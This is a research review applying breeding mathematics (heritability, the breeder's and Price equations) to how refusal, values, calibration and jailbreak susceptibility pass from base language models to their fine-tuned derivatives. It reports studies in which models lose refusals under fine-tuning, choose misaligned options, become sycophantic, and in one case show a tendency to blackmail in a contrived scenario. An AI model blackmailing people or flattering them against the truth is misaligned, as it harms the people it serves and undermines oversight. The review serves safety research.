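Some later training leaves refusal almost unchanged. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two versions of each of two Gemini models. After pretraining, one version received only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, while the production version also went through reinforcement learning. Each model's two versions scored similarly on over-refusal, unsafe answers and most other safety tests. This suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning largely determine these traits in Gemini,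 though the researchers caution that other model families may differ.

### Variation between random seeds

The table shows how much safety scores have varied when only the training seed changed.

| Study | Models | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Five copies of a small Llama model, in the most variable case | Harmful answers from 73% to 82% |
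| *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* | Three copies of each model, under four training objectives | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points in harmful compliance |
| *Safety for Whom?* | Two copies of Qwen3-8B under each of three recipes | Up to 2.3 points in harmful answers and 8.0 points in over-refusal |

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), which studies how to control what a model refuses, found that over-refusal was the least stable of its measures. A survey might therefore find over-refusal less heritable than harmful compliance simply because chance affects it more.

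If the base models' effects had a standard deviation of 10 points and the seeds' effects had one of 2.5, seeds would account for only about 6% of the variance.

Some of the variation in refusals comes from the test rather than training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave the same models the same prompts several times. Even on the setting meant to make answers repeatable, 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, drew a refusal on one attempt and compliance on another. With more random word choice, this rose to between 12% and 24%. Some of these reversals were errors by the automated judge, including at least 9 of the 81 recorded for a Qwen model on the repeatable setting. Anyone who compares single answers from a base model and its derivative will count some of this instability as lost refusals.

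### Sibling models fail on the same jailbreaks

Chang and colleagues traced about four fifths of the variance in refusal to the base model and its pretraining data, but this estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 70% for the pretraining data and from 16% to 59% for the particular base model.

Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed on each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these failure rates between models, correcting for randomness in the answers. The average correlation was 0.984 for two derivatives of the same base model, 0.811 for derivatives of different base models trained on the same data, and 0.779 when both the base model and the data differed.

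Even unrelated models have similar jailbreak profiles, with a correlation of 0.779, because some jailbreaks work on almost every model. Sharing a base model adds 0.205, or 93% of the remaining 0.221. Sharing only the pretraining data adds 0.032, or 14%. By this rough calculation, which jailbreaks work on a model depends almost entirely on its particular base model. How often jailbreaks work overall depends much more on the pretraining data.

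The effect of sharing a base model was nearly the same when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the recipe with others. But all the models in the main comparison had about a billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

The derivatives inherited a tendency to respond to safety training in a particular way. They could not have inherited a habit of refusing, because their base models had no safety training of their own. A base model could respond very well to safety training and still produce derivatives that easily lose their refusals in later fine-tuning. The high variance share in this experiment is therefore relevant to a developer who starts with a raw pretrained model and needs to know how well it responds to safety training, but not to one who starts with a finished assistant and needs to know how well its safeguards last.

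### Values and the data that change them

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions during post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o estimate whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families separately on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers.

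Training the same model on different datasets shifted its answers in different directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of that change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. This matches the training data, where 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political opinions.

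Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. They describe the changes as minimal, but the size depended on the topic. With one popular dataset, no stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, while support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another. The two answers in most training pairs expressed similar opinions, so the training provided little signal to change the models' stances. When the researchers wrote pairs with opposing opinions, direct preference optimization changed the stances strongly, while proximal policy optimization barely moved them.

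These are all changes in the mean. The experiment crosses base models with datasets, but four base models from two families are too few to give a useful estimate of the variance share.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to measuring inheritance. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on nearly the same text, varying only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The base models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned option for what an AI should do in situations such as designing its own successor. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered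 text, 51% for the one given documents about bad behavior and 9% for the one given documents about good behavior.

All four models then received identical post-training. When a system prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training, so about 70% of it survived. The ranking of the four models only partly survived, because the model trained on bad examples went from being the most misaligned to being less misaligned than the ordinary model.

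Even a late change to the base model carried over through post-training. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout.

This experiment's main strength is that it used a common recipe, but the researchers could afford only one pretraining run per condition. They note that their post-training examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the dilemmas in the test. A recipe aimed at those dilemmas might have closed more of the gap. The same effect could explain why opinions in *Value Drifts* seemed to follow the fine-tuning data so closely, since those data contained many opinions on the test topics.

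### Hedging, distress and other dispositions

A model's habits in conversation can also depend heavily on its post-training. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* compared four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, each post-trained differently. Each derivative replied to forum posts after another model had replied, and the researchers counted how often it hedged, or softened its claims. The study emphasizes the results for one derivative, which DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. It hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself, but in only 16% of its replies to either of two Tülu models.

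The environment caused this gap, because the derivative's weights were the same throughout. Each derivative's average over its four conversation partners is a better guide to inheritance. That average is 37% for Meta's own version, 23% and 24% for the Tülu versions, and 22% for DeepSeek's. The four have the same base model, so the differences must come from their recipes or from chance. The measurement is fairly crude. It relies on a list of 18 verbal cues, and its agreement with an AI judge on these models was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

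The study's main comparison between model families doesn't separate descent from training either, because it uses one model from each family, and each family has its own base model and its own training recipe. The results show that a recipe can change hedging a great deal, but they don't show how much of the variance is associated with base models.

Engels and Nanda separated these influences for three of Gemini's traits by training a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts with answers from different teacher models. Confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario persisted when another Gemini model wrote the answers, but largely disappeared when other developers' models wrote them. Signs of distress after repeated criticism hardly depended on the teacher. The Gemini base model also showed more distress than an Olmo base model trained on the same data, which suggests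 that some of the difference came from pretraining, though two base models are too few to estimate how much.

In an equally small crossed experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, models' cognitive biases followed their base model more than their instruction data, which also points to pretraining.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted the choices of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted these choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But for Qwen's instruction-tuned models it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were becoming better at predicting people.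 The mean difference between parents and offspring can therefore change as developers revise their training recipes.

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) reports a variance share, but for models without a pedigree. Kriegmair and Wulff asked ten models to rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, repeating each rating five times. On average, 32.1% of the variance reflected agreement among the models in how they rated the words, and 16.9% reflected a model's consistent differences from the others on particular words. The rest came from a model's general tendency to rate high or low and from randomness.

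The 16.9% shows that models have stable individual differences, without which there would be nothing to inherit. It is not a heritability, because the study didn't compare parents with offspring. Researchers could test whether the differences are inherited by giving the same words to several base models and their derivatives.

### Calibration after post-training

Base models are usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training tends to make them overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) review earlier evidence for this. Calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. Suppose a base model's average confidence is 70% and it answers 70% of questions correctly, while its derivative's is 95% and it answers 80% correctly. Accuracy has risen by 10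 points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 0 to 15 points.

Training and evaluation both help explain the pattern. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. Most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains when unsure.

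*BaseCal* (2026) shows that models from three families are overconfident on general-knowledge questions after post-training. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model, so calibration measured with one wording may not hold for another.

These comparisons show a change in mean calibration that recurs across families. They don't show that calibration has low heritability, because nearly all the base models are well calibrated and so differ too little to tell whether their differences persist.

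The direction of the change also depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3 models, whose developer had finished their training with reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning left the average calibration error at 0.135, about four times the 0.034 that resulted from supervised fine-tuning of the same models. The fine-tuned derivatives also became better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones.

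*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) trained one Qwen model by three methods on the same mathematics problems, so that differences in calibration would mostly reflect the method. Repeating this with twenty base models could measure inheritance, because it would give a slope for each method.

Such an experiment would have to measure confidence the same way in both generations. Researchers can read a base model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, but they often ask a chat model to state its confidence in words. Comparing these two measures would amount to regressing one trait on a different one.

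A derivative may also retain good calibration that doesn't show in its answers. *BaseCal* corrects a derivative's confidence using the derivative's internal activity and signals from its base model. If such corrections work widely, post-training may hide some of what a base model learned about its own uncertainty instead of erasing it.

### Whether capabilities are more heritable than safety traits

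A fair test of whether capabilities carry over more reliably than safety traits would measure both in the same base models and derivatives. It would also need several training recipes, since training only on mathematics will change mathematics scores more than training only on refusal.

The two tests should also be equally reliable. If the true slope were 0.8 for both traits, but the base models' scores had a reliability of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.6 for refusal, the observed slopes would be 0.76 and 0.48. Finally, the scales should be comparable, without a ceiling on one of them.

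No study in this literature meets all these conditions, but some measured safety or values alongside capability in the same derivatives. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared public derivatives with the instruction-tuned models they came from. They measured safety as the average score on five tests of harmful requests, and general ability as the average score on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the changes for seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

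| Derivative | Change in safety (points) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | −9.9 |
| Average | −3.1 | −9.0 |

General ability fell about three times as much as safety, the opposite of what the usual claim suggests. Han and Takahashi's own averages, losses of 4.9 and 9.5 points, differ because they also include the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which is the parent of the instruction-tuned model, not its offspring. They found no average loss of safety in a smaller group of Qwen derivatives.

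Safety was less predictable, however, with changes that had a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 4 for general ability. The safety score may also have missed a good deal, since the "Abliterated" derivative lost only 1.9 points despite being named after a method for removing refusal from a model. Because all seven derivatives have the same parent, the table can't show whether a safer parent would have had safer derivatives.

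*Value Drifts* fits the usual claim better. Bhatia and colleagues found no decline on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in the same models whose opinions had changed so much. The calibration studies also support the claim when accuracy rises and calibration gets worse. But these results are also changes in the mean, and they compare traits measured on very different scales. For example, a shift of 38 points in the probability of a neutral answer has no obvious equivalent on a knowledge test.

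After identical post-training in *Alignment Pretraining*, the models that Tice and colleagues had trained on ordinary text averaged 49% on seven capability tests and scored 34% on the test of misaligned choices, while those trained on good examples throughout got 45% and 9%. The much larger difference in alignment doesn't show that alignment is more heritable than capability, because the researchers deliberately made the base models differ in alignment and kept most of their other training data the same.

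Comparing Chang and colleagues' variance shares with the correlations for capabilities wouldn't settle the question either, because their base models were all the same size, while many of the strongest capability correlations come from models of very different sizes.

The evidence neither confirms nor refutes the general claim that capabilities are more heritable than safety traits. The average changes are inconsistent, and none of these studies reports a slope or a variance share for both kinds of trait in the same models. Chang and colleagues have published the weights of their safety-trained models, so other researchers could make a first direct comparison of refusal and capability by giving those models a capability test and dividing the variance in the same way. The result would apply only to small models trained with one recipe.

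## The breeder's equation and the selection differential

The breeder's equation predicts the results of selection in breeding. It could also predict how refusal rates will change when developers build on some base models and ignore others, but for AI models it covers only part of the change.

### From the regression line to the equation

The breeder's equation follows from the parent–offspring regression line, y = a + bx. If every candidate parent left equally many offspring, the offspring would average

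ȳ = a + bx̄

where x̄ is the mean of the candidates. Now suppose that only some of them reproduce, and that their mean is above x̄ by an amount S, the selection differential. Their offspring average

a + b(x̄ + S) = ȳ + bS

Selection has therefore raised the offspring mean by bS. If offspring would score the same on average as their parents without selection, ȳ equals x̄, and bS is the whole change from one generation to the next. Breeders call this change the response to selection, R. When x is the average of two parents, the slope is h², which gives

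R = h²S

*An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) credits the animal breeder Jay Lush with introducing the breeder's equation in 1943. For organisms that copy themselves, H² replaces h² in the equation.

If the trait follows a normal distribution and breeders keep only the individuals above a cutoff, S depends on the share they keep. The top 20% of a population average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 80% average 0.35. At an h² of 0.5, breeding from the top 20% should raise the next generation's mean by 0.7 standard deviations. *forqs* (2013), a program that simulates inheritance, produced responses that matched the equation at heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with between 20% and 80% of individuals selected. The simulated trait depended on ten genes with equal additive effects, so the population satisfied the equation's assumptions by design.

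### Five base models and four assumptions

The five base models in the earlier example refuse 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of harmful prompts, an average of 70%. Their derivatives average 30%, 34%, 42%, 44% and 50%, or 40% overall, and the regression slope is 0.5. If developers build only on the two base models that refuse most often, which average 85%, S is 15 points and the predicted R is 7.5 points.

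The derivatives of these two models average 47%. Adding 7.5 to the base models' mean of 70 gives 77.5, which is about 30 points too high. Adding it to 40, the mean that all five sets of derivatives would have had without selection, gives 47.5, which is half a point too high. The equation correctly predicts the effect of choosing those base models but leaves out the effect of the recipe, which lowers refusal whichever models developers choose.

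Geneticists call a systematic difference of this kind transmission bias, and the usual form of the equation assumes there is none. It also assumes that the relation between parents and offspring is linear, since otherwise the response would depend on more than the parents' mean. The relation is linear if breeding values and environmental effects are normally distributed, but refusal rates clustered near 100% are far from normal.

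The environment must also stay the same. If testers switched to harder prompts between generations, the resulting fall in refusal would look like a negative response to selection.

Finally, selection must act through the measured trait. Developers may choose a base model for its license or coding ability, and the prediction still holds if those qualities have no separate connection with refusal in its derivatives. But suppose they choose only the 70% model because its derivatives refuse slightly more than the line predicts. S and the predicted response are then both 0, but the derivatives average 42% instead of 40%. All four assumptions can fail in nature and in AI training.

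### Realized heritability

Breeders can also use the equation in reverse. They select parents, measure the response and divide it by the selection differential:

realized h² = R/S

The realized heritability of a trait in AI models depends heavily on the baseline. The change from the base models' mean is 47 − 70 = −23, which gives −23/15, or about −1.5, and that makes no sense as a heritability. The change from the unselected derivatives' mean is 7 points, which gives a realized heritability of 7/15, or 0.47. Animal breeders get this second kind of baseline by keeping an unselected control line under the same conditions. For models, someone would have to apply the same recipe to the base models that developers had passed over.

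Selecting in both directions makes a control unnecessary. The two most cautious base models average 85% and their derivatives 47%, while the two least cautious average 55% and their derivatives 32%. The parents differ by 30 points and the offspring by 15, so the realized heritability is 0.5. The recipe's overall effect cancels out if both groups received it. As with regression, an estimate from so few base models would be very imprecise in practice.

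### Selection among base models

Developers build on some base models far more than others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* says selection happens only when people copy, fine-tune, distill or abandon whole models. It treats the adjustments within one training run as development, like the growth of an animal.

Let q_i′ be the share of the next generation that descends from base model i, whose refusal rate is x_i. Then

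S = Σ q_i′x_i − x̄

The result depends on how the analyst measures the next generation, for example by counting derivatives, their downloads, or the requests they process. The table uses invented shares for the five base models.

| Weighting | 50% model | 60% model | 70% model | 80% model | 90% model | S | Predicted mean of derivatives | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of derivatives | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% | −9 | 35.5 | 35.4 |
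| Downloads of derivatives | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Requests answered by derivatives | 5% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% | +11 | 45.5 | 45.5 |

This pattern could arise if hobbyists made many little-used derivatives of permissive base models while a few popular products came from cautious ones. A survey of a repository would then show selection against refusal, while a sample of conversations would show selection for it. Both results would be correct, because the survey measures the average published model and the sample measures the average answer users receive.

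Each measure also needs rules about what to count. Thirteen of the eighteen direct derivatives in the Granite family tree were quantized copies, so excluding them would greatly reduce that base model's weight. Downloads of the base model are a poor substitute for downloads of its derivatives, because many people download a model only to run it. A merged model can count partly toward each of its parents.

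A large S can arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that developers prefer cautious models. If they picked two of the five base models at random, S would be at least 10 points, positive or negative, for four of the ten possible pairs. Biologists call such random change drift. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates drift from selection in text that AI models write and later models learn from. In its simplest model, a rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but the word can vanish by chance. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a new batch of 10,000 words.

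### The Price equation

The breeder's equation predicts a change, while the Price equation divides up a change that has already happened. George Price published it in 1970, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a short derivation. Let q_i be base model i's share of the original population and y_i the average refusal rate of its derivatives. The change in the mean from base models to derivatives is

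Δ = Σ q_i′y_i − Σ q_ix_i

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′x_i gives

Δ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i)x_i + Σ q_i′(y_i − x_i)

The sum containing q_i′ − q_i is the part due to selection. It compares the base models that developers built on with all the base models, so it equals S. The other sum is the part due to transmission, the average difference between derivatives and their own base models. If w_i = q_i′/q_i is a base model's relative success in leaving derivatives, the same equation is

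Δ = Cov(w, x) + E[w(y − x)]

where E is the average over the original population.

In the example, each base model starts with a share of one fifth. The two most cautious end with half each, and the other three end with nothing. The selection term is

0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 − 0.2 × (50 + 60 + 70) = +15

The derivatives of the two chosen models refuse 36 and 40 points less than their parents, so the transmission term is

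0.5 × (−36) + 0.5 × (−40) = −38

The two terms add up to −23 percentage points, the full change from 70% to 47%. Developers chose more cautious parents, which raised refusal, but the recipe lowered it by more than twice as much.

Not all of the −38 is a general effect of the recipe. Frank gives another way of dividing the same change:

Δ = Cov(w, y) + E(y − x)

Here the terms are +7 and −30. The −30 is the average loss across all five base models, whether or not anyone built on them. The chosen models lose 8 points more than this average because the recipe lowers high refusal rates more than low ones, as a slope below 1 implies.

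The breeder's equation follows from this version if there is no transmission bias, meaning E(y − x) is zero, and if the derivatives' deviations from the regression line are unrelated to which base models developers chose. The second condition makes Cov(w, y) equal to bS. In the example, bS is 7.5 but the covariance is 7, because the derivatives of the 80% model fall one point below the line.

Frank sees uses for both versions. He gives the example of very sick animals that never reproduce but would have had unusual offspring if they did. These animals affect E(y − x) even though they contribute nothing to the next generation. The version with +15 and −38 avoids this problem and is also easier to apply to public models, because it requires scores only for derivatives that exist. The version with +7 and −30 requires derivatives of every base model, which means running an experiment.

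### Families within families and models without parents

Users also choose among the derivatives of a single base model. Suppose three derivatives of the 80% model refuse 34%, 44% and 54% of the prompts, and only the most cautious one has users. Weighted by use, the family's average is 54% instead of 44%, so its apparent loss in transmission is 26 points instead of 36. Applying the Price equation again within the family separates those 26 points into a loss of 36 from the recipe and a gain of 10 from users' choices. Frank notes that biologists use this nested form of the equation to study selection among groups.

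The standard equation assumes that every member of the new generation has a parent. Models pretrained from scratch do not, at least in terms of weights. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a term for such newcomers. If a quarter of the new models were pretrained from scratch and refused 90% of the prompts on average, the overall change would be

0.75 × (−23) + 0.25 × (90 − 70) = −12.25

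The newcomers would hide almost half of the decline within lineages.

### An identity with no mechanism

The Price equation can't be wrong, because its derivation uses only arithmetic. Frank quotes two critics, Nowak and Highfield, who call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology and argue that people who use it can wrongly think they have built a model. Frank accepts that it is an identity but points out that the analysis of variance is one too, and that rewriting a quantity can make relations easier to see. He also concedes that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population over several rounds of selection.

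*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) likewise notes that the equation does not specify a mechanism for either of its terms. The transmission term in the example would be −38 whether the recipe had weakened refusal or the testers had switched to harder prompts, and distinguishing the two would require a controlled comparison.

When the trait is fitness itself, which for a base model could mean its success in attracting developers, the selection term is the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, so it can't be negative. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses this result to show that, without mutation, average fitness rises until only the fittest types remain. But selection can raise or lower a trait such as refusal, depending on its covariance with fitness.

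Within a single training run, the population can be a model's possible answers rather than a set of models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation in this setting by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The sum of the Price estimates from each training step closely matched this rise in sycophancy. The transmission term was zero because a sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model writes it. Across generations of models, the transmission term can be larger than the selection term, as the refusal example shows.

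### Genetic algorithms

Computer scientists have applied breeders' mathematics to artificial populations since the 1990s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, recombines and mutates the better ones, and repeats this for many generations. In 1993 Heinz Mühlenbein and Dirk Schlierkamp-Voosen designed a "breeder genetic algorithm" that keeps only the top fraction of each generation, as a livestock breeder might. They used the response to selection and the selection differential to predict how fast the population would improve.

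Hideki Asoh and Mühlenbein followed in 1994 with a method for estimating heritability in such populations by splitting the genetic variance into additive and other parts. In 1995 Lee Altenberg used Price's theorem to analyze why genetic algorithms work. He argued that their performance depends on how parents' fitness relates to the fitness of the offspring they produce through recombination and mutation.

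In the simulated robots of De Carlo and colleagues, the heritability of speed (h²) was 0.74 when the genome listed the robot's parts directly and 0.35 when it contained rules for growing them. By the breeder's equation, the same selection differential should produce about twice the response in the first group as in the second.

These populations fit the equation better than model lineages do. Their parents recombine, and the programmer fixes the rules of inheritance for the whole experiment, whereas developers of language models can change the training recipe with every generation.

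### Image models trained on their own output

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) also applied the breeder's equation to modern generative models in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts, on collections such as 1,008 pictures of Pokémon. They then had the fine-tuned model generate one image per prompt, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those images, and repeated the process for six rounds. Image quality collapsed in all four collections.

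The kind of damage depended mostly on the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the image. At a scale of 1.0 the images became blurry, and at 7.5 they developed exaggerated details, repeated patterns and saturated colors. A scale of 2.5 worked best for the Pokémon images.

Yoon and colleagues modeled these changes as truncation selection on the amount of fine detail in an image. They treated a guidance scale of 7.5 as if only the most detailed 5% of images reproduced, and a scale of 1.0 as if only the least detailed 30% did. They used the formula for realized heritability, which divides the change in the population mean by the selected images' advantage over the mean before selection. In this model, average detail eventually changes by a constant amount each round, while its variance settles at a fixed level. The predicted curves matched the measured ones well.

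This is limited support for the breeder's equation because the main experiment put every generated image into the next training set, without selection. Yoon and colleagues also chose the truncation points and the environmental variance themselves, and these choices determine the heritability. With their settings for the high guidance scale, heritability starts at about 0.05 and levels off near 0.13. A direct test would train one model on only the most detailed images and another on a random sample, then compare the difference between their outputs with the difference between the two training sets.

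The lineage is also unusual because each round restarts from the original model. All inheritance therefore passes through the images, much as the preference for owls passed through number sequences in the experiment by Vo and colleagues.

### Selection on recipes

Developers choose recipes as well as base models, and a successful recipe can spread from one lineage to another. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* gives an identity for this kind of selection. Let α be a measurable trait of a recipe and f the recipe's expected fitness, or how much developers reuse it. Then

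mean α of reused recipes − mean α of all recipes = Cov(f, α)/f̄

where f̄ is the average fitness. This is the selection term of the Price equation with recipes in place of models. For example, suppose three recipes devote 0%, 10% and 20% of their training examples to safety, and developers reuse them once, twice and three times. The average share of safety examples is 10% among the three recipes but 13.3% among the six reuses. The covariance is 6.7 and the mean fitness is 2, which gives the same difference of 3.3 points.

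In the original proposition, α measures how strongly post-training adds the kinds of task on which developers later judge the model. If more of this training never makes the results worse, other things being equal, and better results always lead to more reuse, the covariance can't be negative, so the average α of reused recipes will be at least as high as before. The first condition can fail if training improves a proxy for good performance while damaging actual performance, or if it weakens other capabilities.

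The identity gives a selection differential for recipes but not the response to selection. Developers can copy a recipe exactly, so its traits may pass on almost perfectly, but its effect on refusal can still differ from one base model to another. The proposition is also purely theoretical, and according to its source, its assumptions about selection are more plausible for controlled populations of small models than for the commercial market. In that market, safety examples might lower the benchmark scores that developers use to choose recipes. The covariance would then be negative, and recipes with less safety training would spread even if no developer wanted a less cautious model.

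## Why the breeder's equation mispredicts

The breeder's equation has a good record in plant and animal breeding, where people choose the parents and keep conditions fairly steady, but it often fails in the wild. *Explaining stasis* (Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk, 2001) noted how rarely researchers had directly observed evolutionary change in natural populations. *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild* (Pujol, Blanchet and colleagues, 2018) reported that long-term studies still usually do not find the expected response, even in heritable traits under selection. The reasons have plausible counterparts in model lineages, but most of these counterparts are inferences, since there is little direct evidence from language models.

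### Heritable traits that stay the same

Red deer stags with larger antlers father more calves. Kruuk, Slate and colleagues (2002), in *Antler Size in Red Deer*, estimated the heritability of antler mass at 0.33 and found that relative breeding success rose by 0.44 for each standard deviation of antler size. The breeder's equation multiplies these two numbers and predicts an increase of roughly 0.15 standard deviations per generation, but antler size did not evolve.

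The breeder's equation also mispredicts changes in the size of Soay sheep on the Scottish island of Hirta, where researchers have followed individual sheep since 1985. In *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012) estimated a selection differential of 7.52 kg for adult weight and a heritability of about 0.076. From these estimates, the equation predicts a gain of 0.57 kg per generation, but the sheep have become smaller.

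Morrissey and colleagues compared this prediction with one from Robertson's secondary theorem of selection:

R = Cov_A(w, z)

Here w is an animal's lifetime number of offspring relative to the average, z is its trait, and Cov_A is the additive genetic part of their covariance. The breeder's equation assumes that a share h² of this covariance is genetic. With Robertson's theorem, researchers instead estimate the genetic part directly, from how the trait and reproductive success vary together among relatives.

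| Trait | Breeder's equation (± standard error) | Robertson's theorem (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.57 ± 0.25 kg | −0.01 ± 0.41 kg |
| Hind leg length | +1.6 ± 0.5 mm | −1.1 ± 1.3 mm |
| Horn length | +12.2 ± 5.3 mm | +12.6 ± 9.1 mm |

The two methods give consistent results for horns but not for body size. For weight and leg length, reproductive success was more weakly related to the genetic part of the trait than to the nongenetic part. The difference was clear for leg length but only just significant for weight.

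The equation doesn't always fail in wild populations. In *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, its prediction roughly matched the estimated genetic change in when red deer give birth, although the researchers could not rule out coincidence. Some failures may also come from statistical error. Pujol and colleagues point out that estimates of additive variance are often imprecise, and that they are too high when the analysis ignores an environment that relatives share.

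### A shared environmental cause

A well-fed stag grows larger antlers and wins more fights, but its calves don't inherit the effects of its diet. If food causes most of the association between antler size and breeding success, the selection differential is positive even if stags with genes for large antlers have no advantage. In *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson warn that the equation depends on strong assumptions about what causes differences in reproduction.

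Something similar could happen if a developer's marketing budget affected both a base model's test score and its popularity. Suppose two well-funded developers test their base models with a careful system prompt that raises the refusal rate by 20 points, and promote the models so heavily that all derivatives come from them.

| Base model | Refusal rate without the prompt | Measured refusal rate | Share of derivatives |
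|---|---|---|---|
| A (promoted) | 50% | 70% | Half |
| B (promoted) | 70% | 90% | Half |
| C | 50% | 50% | None |
| D | 70% | 70% | None |

The measured rates average 70% for all four models and 80% for the two that have derivatives, so S is 10 points. The weights account for half of the measured variance (100 of 200), so H² is 0.5 and the predicted response is 5 points. But without the system prompt, those two models average 60%, the same as all four. If the derivatives are faithful copies and testers omit the prompt, the response is zero.

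Testing every base model with the same system prompt would make S zero in this example, and the prediction would be correct.

### A changing environment

Changes in conditions between generations can also hide a real response to selection. In *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda*, Ozgul and colleagues (2009) used a version of the Price equation that accounts for age to break down the change in weight of female Soay sheep. Selection added 185 grams a year. Growth and changes in the population's age structure added another 1,966 grams, while differences between lambs and their mothers subtracted 2,232, for a net loss of 81 grams a year.

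Most of that large negative term reflects lambs being smaller than adults. But daughters also weighed about 150 grams less than their mothers had at the same age, because ewes that breed before they finish growing have small lambs. This left at most 35 grams a year for a response to selection. Lambs were also growing more slowly than before, partly because milder winters allowed small, slow-growing ones to survive.

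Over two decades, fledgling collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland became lighter for their size, although selection favored heavier birds and their estimated breeding values rose. Merilä, Kruuk and Sheldon concluded in 2001 that a worsening environment had hidden a genetic response to selection. But *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution*, by Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues, later showed that conclusions drawn from breeding values estimated this way are often biased and overconfident.

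Crop breeders remove the effect of changes in the environment by growing old and new varieties side by side from stored seed, as *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* describes. These trials showed that US maize yields had risen by about 1% per year of a variety's release over 70 years. Stored weights make the same comparison possible for language models. Running old and new models on the same current test removes the effect of changes in the test, and applying the same current recipe to old and new base models does the same for changes in the recipe.

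The environment can also change selection and heritability together. *Environmental Coupling of Selection and Heritability Limits Evolution* found that selection for heavier Soay lambs was strong in harsh conditions, when genetic variance was low, and weaker in good conditions, when genetic variance was higher. Suppose S is 4 and h² is 0.1 in harsh years, and S is 1 and h² is 0.4 in good years. The response is 0.4 in both, but multiplying the average S of 2.5 by the average h² of 0.25 gives 0.625, which is over 50% too high.

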